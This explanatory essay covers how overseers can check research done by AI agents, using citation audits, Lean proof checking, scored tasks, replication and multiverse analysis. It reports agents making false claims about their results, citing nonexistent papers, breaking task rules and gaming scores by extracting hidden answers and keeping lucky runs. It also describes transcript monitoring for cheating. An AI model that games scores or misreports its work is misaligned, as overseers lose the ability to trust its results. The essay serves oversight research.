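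An agent that was honest in one part of the run could still make a false claim in another. One agent received a false hint about the particles, tested it and correctly rejected it. It then defended its choice of measurement by claiming a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its table showed 6.73.

### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng and colleagues applied several of these checks to 75 papers in May 2026. They call their standard Chain-of-Evidence: every claim must lead, through recorded steps, to a source that supports it. Five research systems each worked on five problems in computer systems, such as arranging language models across GPUs, and wrote three papers on each. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit had four checks:

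- Score verification reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the paper, allowing for normal variation between runs.
- Specification violation looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Five AI judgments decide by majority.
- Reference verification searches scholarly databases for each cited work.
- Method-code alignment asks an AI judge, several times over, whether the method section describes the submitted code. Simplifications are acceptable, but a different algorithm is not.

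| System | Reported score confirmed | Papers whose code broke the rules | Nonexistent references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

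The score check covers 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the computer's speed. No check covers conclusions, and the reference check does not test whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it.

One of AI Scientist-v2's papers repeats the invented team's mistake almost exactly. The system's selected solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which Meng and colleagues traced to one of the system's ablations. The writer had received summaries from every stage of the search and took a score from the wrong one. The same thing happened in three other papers, though one of them reported a score lower than the true one.

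Some score checks failed for more innocent reasons. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because they relied on files that were missing when the auditors ran them separately. In contrast, a paper by the same system reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper had used its own measure and compared it consistently with a baseline, so the text did not contradict itself.

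ScientistOne's good results probably come partly from how it writes. Before drafting, it tags every factual claim with its evidence, such as a line in a log. A separate program checks the draft against the tags, and the system then rewrites or removes what fails. Of 639 numerical claims in its papers, 627 matched their tagged source to within 5%. That margin is too generous for many purposes. The invented team's 87.3% would pass even if it were checked against the correct file, because it is within 5% of 85.0%.

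Meng and colleagues built both ScientistOne and the audit around the same standard, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the individual faults. People confirmed every failure in the first three checks, but nobody searched systematically for faults that the audit had missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's own work, where a program that ScientistOne wrote rearranged data to exploit a gap in the scoring. AI-Researcher's one violation was for the same trick. Only one of the five judgments flagged it in ScientistOne's case, so the table shows zero for ScientistOne. DeepScientist also used the trick, but only two of five judgments flagged it, too few to count as a violation.

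AI Scientist-v2 was also a poor match for the tasks. Its developers designed it for training machine-learning models, and the auditors had to rewrite many of its instructions. The auditors had put the scoring program into its starting code, and most of its violations came from using that program to tune its solutions. Meng and colleagues say readers should leave AI Scientist-v2 out of comparisons of rule-breaking and of how well the code matches the method.

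They consider its score results valid, but those results also warrant caution because the auditors changed how the system chose its final solution and did not regenerate the papers. As a result, the paper and the audited code drew on different algorithms in all 15 runs. This could explain some of the mismatched scores, though the 25.39 has a known source.

Excluding AI Scientist-v2, ScientistOne still does best, but its lead is small on some checks. DeepScientist had only one fewer confirmed score, and AI-Researcher had two fewer papers that matched their code. An overseer choosing a system should want an audit by someone who built none of them. The faults are still worth looking for in any system's papers.

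### How many claims to trace

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker found 14,577 numbers in 99 papers, or about 147 per paper. Citations, methods and conclusions can easily bring the total to 200 claims in a paper, which is too many for most overseers to trace by hand. Tracing a random sample gives a rough idea of how reliable the rest are.

Suppose 10 of the 200 claims are unsupported and the overseer traces 30 at random. The overseer misses all 10 if they are all among the 170 untraced claims. The probability of this is 170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191, or about 19%.

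| Unsupported claims among 200 | Chance that a sample of 30 misses them all | Sample needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 191 |
| 5 | 44% | 90 |
| 10 | 19% | 51 |
| 20 | 3% | 27 |

Checking a sample of claims can detect widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single fatal error. Even if all 30 sampled claims check out, 17 of the 200 could be unsupported, since a paper with that many would still pass about 6% of the time. These figures assume that tracing a claim always reveals whether it is supported. If the overseer only searches for the bare value, and that search passes 90% of unsupported claims, the chance of missing all ten unsupported claims in a paper rises from 19% to about 86%.

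The overseer should therefore first trace every claim that the main conclusion depends on. In the invented paper, those are the two scores and the claim that both programs were run on the same test. The overseer can then trace a random sample of the other claims.

Checking only a paper's headline numbers could miss problems with its other numbers. The official judge in *Into the Unknown* had an average of 2.4 questions per paper about whether numbers could be traced, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. Yet Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified only 14% of the numbers in that model's papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6-Astra. The checker fails to certify many sound numbers, but it did not seem to do this more often for one agent than for another. Most likely, Opus 5.5 reported its main results correctly and the others less carefully, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues have not confirmed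 this.

Errors also come in groups, because a dozen sentences can draw on one faulty table. When a claim fails, the overseer should trace every other claim that came from the same table or agent before going back to the random list.

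## Proofs and scored tasks that can be checked directly

Tracing claims takes records and a lot of reading, but the overseer can test some results directly. If a team reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the overseer can check by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the agents found them. This works if the test settles the exact claim the team makes and the team cannot influence the test. Formal proofs come close to meeting both conditions, but tasks with a numerical score often only seem to meet them.

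### What a proof checker does

A formal proof spells out every step, even those that an ordinary mathematical proof leaves for other mathematicians to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that a computer does the checking, with a program called a proof assistant. Lean is the one most mathematicians use. Its library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

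The author writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean as built around this "small trusted component". The rest of Lean helps people and AI models find proofs, and mistakes there do little harm because the kernel checks the resulting proof. If an agent guesses wrong or relies on a teammate's false lemma, the kernel rejects the proof at the step that fails. A bad handoff wastes the team's time, but the error doesn't reach the overseer.

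Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most overseers to demand them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the theorem in the team's paper. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An agent could easily disprove this version and report a computer-checked disproof of Fermat's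 Last Theorem.

An expert can spot that mistake at a glance, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the formal statement of that theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

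The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees Lean files beside a paper could easily assume so.

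A reviewer next needs to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, and a placeholder called "sorry" lets an unfinished proof compile. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. Any other entry means the proof is unfinished, depends on an extra assumption, or includes a calculation that the kernel did not check.

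The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. Lean code can change how Lean interprets a statement and run commands on the computer that compiles it. The manual recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator. The overseer writes the theorem in a separate "challenge" file. Comparator compiles the team's code in a sealed-off sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. It then runs the kernel on that data and checks that the proved statement matches the challenge.

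Kernels can have bugs too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July 2026 a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture, produced with AI assistance, passed both the official kernel and an outdated version of an independent one. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it, so the kernels are not entirely independent. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs con-leche. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against those bugs.

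### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

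The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. It answers four questions that Buzzard had posed eight days earlier for any Lean proof, especially one written by AI.

| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | A definition is wrong, or the code covers only a lesser result | The proof uses Mathlib's own statement, which experts had vetted |
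| Does the code compile? | The files are incomplete or contain errors | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | The code changes what the statement means | Two independent tools matched it to a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | A kernel has a bug | The official kernel and several independent ones accepted it |

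The formal statement is short enough to read. It is that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. It also excludes the input 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean requires one. More than a year before the proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work that put this statement into Mathlib, so, like a preregistered hypothesis, the statement could not have been adjusted to fit the result.

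Outsiders could repeat the checks without Anthropic's help. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof and its hashes, so anyone with about 100 GB of memory can check it without compiling the code. The con-leche kernel took just over three minutes on a large computer, and nanoda, a kernel written by a different developer, took 28 minutes. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean at the time could not check the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. This was not evidence against the proof, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it.

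*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, run at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. That version passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, with six kernels accepting it.

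Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude wrote most of con-leche under human supervision. Shared blind spots would be a serious objection if Claude had been judging prose, but they matter much less here because Claude Code only started the programs and collected their output. The verdicts came from the kernels, which anyone can run again.

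### Is a correct proof enough?

Two months before this proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems. But they objected that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. A proof that exists only as Lean code is the extreme case of what worried them.

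In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret an AI's proof in the same way.

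The comparison is limited because human authors presumably understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, whereas nobody can have read 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis before the announcement. Rubinstein has begun interpreting those pages in a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, which reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered assumptions in classical language. The guide does not yet prove any of the 13 in full.

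None of this casts doubt on the theorem. An overseer who only needs to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true can accept the proof as it is. If the purpose was to get a method that other mathematicians could use, the Lean code alone isn't enough, and the specification should also have required a readable explanation.

### Nine agents and one score

Logic alone can't settle most research questions. For an experiment, the nearest equivalent to a proof is a score that a program calculates, such as accuracy on a set of test questions. Anthropic tried this with weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how to train a strong AI model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI more capable than they are.

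Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents' goal was to raise the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

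PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "student" is the strong model after the weak one has trained it, and the "best possible score" is the strong model's score after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time at a total cost of about $18,000. The two scores reflect different kinds of effort, because the humans were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

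The result held up only partly elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of two methods on new tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, in training Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect their adaptation was too simple, and one trial of one method can't rule that out.

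The agents also gamed the score by exploiting patterns in the data, using the scoring service to learn some of the hidden answers, and keeping lucky runs. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the results.

### Why the best of many attempts scores too high

Unlike a formal proof, a scored result can pass by luck. Trying many versions inflates the best score just as repeating a single run does. Suppose each of the 12 configurations in the invented example would answer 85.5% of all possible questions correctly. On the 1,000-question test, chance alone would then give each score a standard deviation of √(0.855 × 0.145 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points.

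A single configuration has a 5.6% chance of scoring 87.3% or more. If the scores vary independently, the chance that at least one of the 12 scores that high is 1 − 0.944¹², or 50%. So even if the team had released configuration 7 and reported its real score, the 87.3% could have come from a program no better than the other 11.

| Equally good versions scored | Average score of the best one | Inflation |
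|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | None |
| 12 | 87.3% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 88.2% | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

Related versions usually get many of the same questions right, which makes the real inflation smaller. The inflation grows if each new attempt builds on the last winner, because luck can accumulate. A measure such as PGR also magnifies the error. If only 10 points separate the teacher from the best possible score, an inflation of 1.8 points adds 0.18 to the PGR.

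The agents in Anthropic's experiment could request scores without limit, so the test set was in effect part of their development data. Luck is still unlikely to explain most of the 0.97 result, because the same method reached 0.94 on math.

### How to set up a scored task

These results suggest four steps for the overseer:

1. Keep the test answers and the scoring program where the agents can't reach them, so that they can't tune their work to it as AI Scientist-v2 did in the Chain-of-Evidence audit. Wen and colleagues removed the answers from the sandboxes, but detailed scores still gave some of them away. A rounded score, or a simple pass or fail, reveals less.
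2. Limit how often the team can request a score. The limit has to be severe. Wen and colleagues found that only about ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the gaming, and that under looser limits the agents just planned their submissions more carefully. The table points the same way for luck, since going from 1,000 attempts to 100 removes less than a quarter of the inflation.
3. Score the delivered program again, on questions that nobody has used for scoring before. Do this once, after the team has finished. With 1,000 questions, the new score will usually fall within about two points of the true one. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.
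4. Test the method on a task the team never saw. Fresh questions of the same kind are not enough. In Anthropic's math and coding tasks, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on a separate test set meant to be different from the training data.

The fourth step is the most informative and the easiest to get wrong, because the new task has to resemble the intended use. If Anthropic had tested the best method only on math, the result of 0.94 would have looked like near-complete success, and the weaker result on code would have come as a surprise later.

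### Ten alignment failures

In a later study, Anthropic built several of these precautions into the setup. Claude looked for ways to correct ten alignment failures in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method was scored on public benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. Claude closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

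The comparison with people is uneven here too. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not revise their methods after seeing a score, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Some of the difference may therefore come from repeated scoring, although results on withheld benchmarks suggest that much of it is real.

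The methods did better on a production-scale model this time. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic cautions that its tests are only proxies for behavior in real use, and it did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Besides scoring the results, the overseers in this study had a monitoring agent read every method before it was run and had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 transcripts of the research for cheating. The search found attempts in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

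## Re-running the analysis and repeating the experiment

Most research produces neither a formal proof nor a score that settles the question, so the overseer has to test it by redoing part of the work. The table lists five ways to do that, ordered from least to most effort.

| Test | What changes | What it can rule out | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code in a clean environment | The computer | Missing files; numbers the code does not produce | Any mistake in the code or data |
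| Change the random seed | The program's random choices | A result that came from one lucky run | Any mistake that affects every run |
| Vary reasonable analytic choices | For example, which data to exclude | A result that depends on one of those choices | Faults in the data; bugs in shared code |
| Have a separate team rebuild the method from its description | The code | Programming errors; steps the paper leaves out | Faults in the data or in the described method |
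| Collect new data | The data | Chance patterns and quirks of the original sample | Flaws in a design that both studies share |

### Why a faithful rerun repeats the mistake

A clean environment is a fresh computer that holds only the files the team released. If the program runs there and gives the reported numbers, the team did not depend on a file it forgot to include, and nobody altered the numbers afterwards. But re-running the same code with the same data and seed normally repeats the same steps, so a mistake in the code produces the same wrong number again.

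Suppose the invented team's scoring script counts blank answers as correct, and configuration 4 leaves 30 of the 1,000 questions blank. Its true score is 82.0%, but every rerun gives 85.0%. A new seed might move the score by a few tenths of a point, and new program settings would not change the scoring script, so neither would correct the error. A separate team that writes its own scoring script would probably find it. New questions would not expose it if the overseer scored the answers with the old script. Any reused part can carry over a mistake, so the overseer should know exactly what a "new" experiment reuses.

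Changing the seed is still worth the small effort, because it shows how much of the difference between two results is due to luck. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and the team runs each of two methods five times. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 points. A lead of 1.3 points is about twice that, which is not quite significant with so few runs. The overseer should choose the seeds, because otherwise the team can try 50 and report the best five.

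### How often human research passes

Human researchers' work often fails these tests too. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to comment on the replication plans. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a significant effect. The replications were large enough that about 89 of those 97 should have succeeded if the reported effects had been real and correctly measured, but only 35 did. On average, the effects in the replications were half as large as in the original studies.

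The most recent results on this scale come from SCORE, a project funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. SCORE published its main findings on the social and behavioral sciences in 2026 and covered three of the five tests.

| Test | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 143 papers | 54% reproduced precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Same data, other analysts | 100 studies, at least five analysts each | 34% of reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size, 74% the same conclusion |
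| New data | 164 papers | 49% replicated |

The first row describes the easier cases, because SCORE could get the data for only 24% of the 600 papers it had sampled.

Many results from human researchers also fail to replicate, so one failed replication is weak evidence that the agents did anything wrong. The result may still be true. If a study just reaches p = .05 and its estimate is exactly right, an identical repeat has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as much data as the original study. Comparing the two effect sizes, with their margins of error, is more informative than asking whether both were significant.

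A 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann shows how much a result can depend on the analyst. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratio ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds. The teams reached different results because they made different but defensible choices about which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

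### AI agents as reproducers

AI agents have become good at re-running a published analysis, the test that takes the least work. CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can reproduce published papers in computer science, social science and medicine from their released code and data. On the hardest version, where the agent has to work out how to install and run everything, the best score was 21% in September 2024. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95%, once researchers had corrected grading errors by hand. ReAgent, the 2026 auditor described earlier, was also right about most of the repositories it tested, though these came from an automated research system, not from journals.

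The bigger obstacle now is missing material. Many of ReAgent's repositories, for example, lacked datasets and trained models, a problem that a better agent could not have fixed.

An agent that rebuilds a method should not see the reported result. If it has seen that the reported result is 85.0%, it can keep adjusting its program until it gets that number, and each adjustment may look like a bug fix. An agent from a different model family than the original team's is also less likely to misread an ambiguous description in the same way.

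### Multiverse analysis

Fa and Culjak (2026) show in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* how easily an agent can steer an analysis. They gave two agents the same data from a 2017–2018 US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could decide whom to include, how to weight the answers, what to adjust for and how to construct the depression score.

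Both agents got the result they were looking for. The agent looking for a link found that scores on a depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = .0006). The other agent found that scores were 0.005 points higher for the same increase (p = .855).

The two agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link it was supposed to disprove. The link is also tiny, which a reader who saw only the p-value would miss.

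An overseer who received only one of these reports couldn't tell how many other analyses were possible. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. With two ways to weight the vitamin D data, three rules for whom to include, four sets of factors to adjust for and two depression scores, there are 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses. If nearly all of them give a similar estimate, the conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. If the effect appears only under one rule for whom to include, the overseer can focus on whether that rule makes sense.

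The 48 results are not independent evidence, because they all use the same data. A team could raise the share of favorable results by adding near-copies of the analysis it likes, so the overseer should agree on the list of analyses before anyone sees the results. A multiverse can't reveal an error that all its analyses share. If illness keeps people indoors and also makes them depressed, and the survey measured illness badly, all 48 analyses could show the same misleading link.

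Running 48 versions of an analysis properly was a lot of work for human analysts. An agent can do it in an afternoon, so a team of agents has little reason to submit just one.

### Why data analysis has no quick test

Coding agents test their programs and revise them when a test fails. Each failure rules out some wrong programs. Fa and Culjak argue that an agent analyzing data has no such test, because the code runs equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Another round of analysis usually adds one more plausible explanation. Ruling out explanations requires new measurements, ideally from an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different outcomes.

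They propose treating claims that agents draw from existing data as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They also want each paper to include the best attempt to refute its own claim, since an agent can attack an analysis as easily as it can produce one. The guest editor of the agents' journal did this by turning criticisms into scripts. A system called POPPER already designs such tests and controls its rate of false positives as evidence accumulates. But it works on existing databases, so it can't supply the experiment needed to confirm a claim.

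Simulations can't fully replace a real experiment either. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for filtering out weak ideas but warns that agents are good at finding and exploiting the places where a simulation departs from reality. Real tests remain slow because cells need time to grow and clinical trials need volunteers. A single laboratory test may also settle little, since *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each one in biomedicine as only "partially informative".

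### Who did the experiment, and what it tested

Robin, a multi-agent system that the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in 2025, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its agents read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. FutureHouse's scientists tested the drugs on cultured cells, and Robin analyzed the data and proposed the next round. The best candidate was ripasudil, a drug already used in Japan for glaucoma. The experiments support the claim that ripasudil makes these cells clear more debris in a dish, but they don't show that it protects sight. FutureHouse, which built Robin, also ran the experiments.

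Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how an outside user, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, tested Google's Co-Scientist, which uses a group of agents to propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Peltz picked two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration.

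This is good evidence about the two drugs but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. Two of the five drugs worked. If the five had been divided between them at random, both that worked would have been among Co-Scientist's three in 3 of the 10 possible cases.

Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, and Anthropic had two outside firms make and test them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. One of the firms, Adaptyv Bio, says that it and Anthropic are releasing the sequences and experimental data, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements.

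### Was the answer already known?

Co-Scientist's best-known success was on a problem posed by José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of genetic elements that can carry antibiotic resistance spreads between species of bacteria. They found that the elements take tails from different viruses and use them to enter different hosts. In 2024, before the team had published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with the team's own at the top. Google told Penadés that the system had no access to the team's files.

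Penadés's team had produced the laboratory evidence before Co-Scientist was given the question. The dispute is about how much Co-Scientist had to work out for itself. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these elements take tails from viruses, and that this paper was part of Co-Scientist's input. Penadés acknowledged that the pieces were already in print and said that the system had put them together. Co-Scientist still had to infer that tails from different viruses let the elements enter different hosts. That step is useful, but much smaller than "a decade of work in two days" suggests. *Conjecture Machines* does not mention the 2023 paper.

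A similar question applies to the finding that Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search by about 950 Claude agents through a huge collection of protein data. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents' only instruction was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. In 21.5 hours, they scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

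One report described a known type of enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, with a partner gene beside it and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defense system used in gene editing. Anthropic calls the combination ART.

Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory work and found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs, which suggests that the row does something. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and Anthropic says that the system's function is unknown. So the experiments support the existence of the system but not the comparison with gene editing. An overseer would also want to know what happened to the other 18 of the 19 reports, to judge how often the reports yield good leads.

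The search was more independent than the study as a whole. According to the technical report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the search ran "without human intervention", but the authors directed the later analysis.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published this, but they had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it for work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he can't prove that it did. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and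 that its biologists have no access to those conversations.

A trace could settle part of this by showing every database and paper the agents opened during the 21.5 hours. It would not show what the model had absorbed in training, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for that. The dispute doesn't affect whether ART exists. If Mestre is right, two groups found the same thing, which makes the finding more credible but less new.

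### Checking a report sentence by sentence

Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spinoff, introduced Kosmos in November 2025. Kosmos takes a dataset and a goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its report cites the code or paper behind it, so Edison was able to have independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports.

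| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation that combines several findings | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

People quote the overall accuracy of 79.4%, but readers act on the interpretations, and about two in five of those were wrong or unsupported. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. A conclusion that rests on several statements is also less reliable than any one of them. If each statement has a 79.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a set of five will be entirely right only 32% of the time.

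Kosmos's developers also describe seven discoveries. Three match findings that human researchers had made but Kosmos did not read during its run. As with Penadés, such a match is a good test of the answer if the system could not have seen the human finding.

### A-Lab and the specialists

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders while software plans the recipes and interprets the results. A-Lab used machine learning rather than a team of language-model agents, but it raised the same problem for an overseer. The paper reported that in 17 days A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 that computer models had predicted.

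The software identified each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The software calculated the pattern the predicted structure should give and adjusted the calculation to fit the measured pattern. A good fit counted as a success.

In 2024, a group of chemists led by Josh Leeman reviewed the diffraction patterns and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They questioned whether the automated fitting was reliable and pointed out that it had ignored possible disorder. In a disordered crystal, two elements can share the same positions at random, instead of each having its own. Because the predictions assumed order, a known disordered compound could be mistaken for a new ordered one. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) explains that powder diffraction can distinguish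 the two only if the analyst fits both models to the data.

Later work supports the concern about disorder. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examined 35 of A-Lab's reported successes and found that 22 had a disordered relative that other researchers had already reported. Someone should have checked those 22 cases for disorder, though the finding doesn't prove that A-Lab made the disordered version in all of them.

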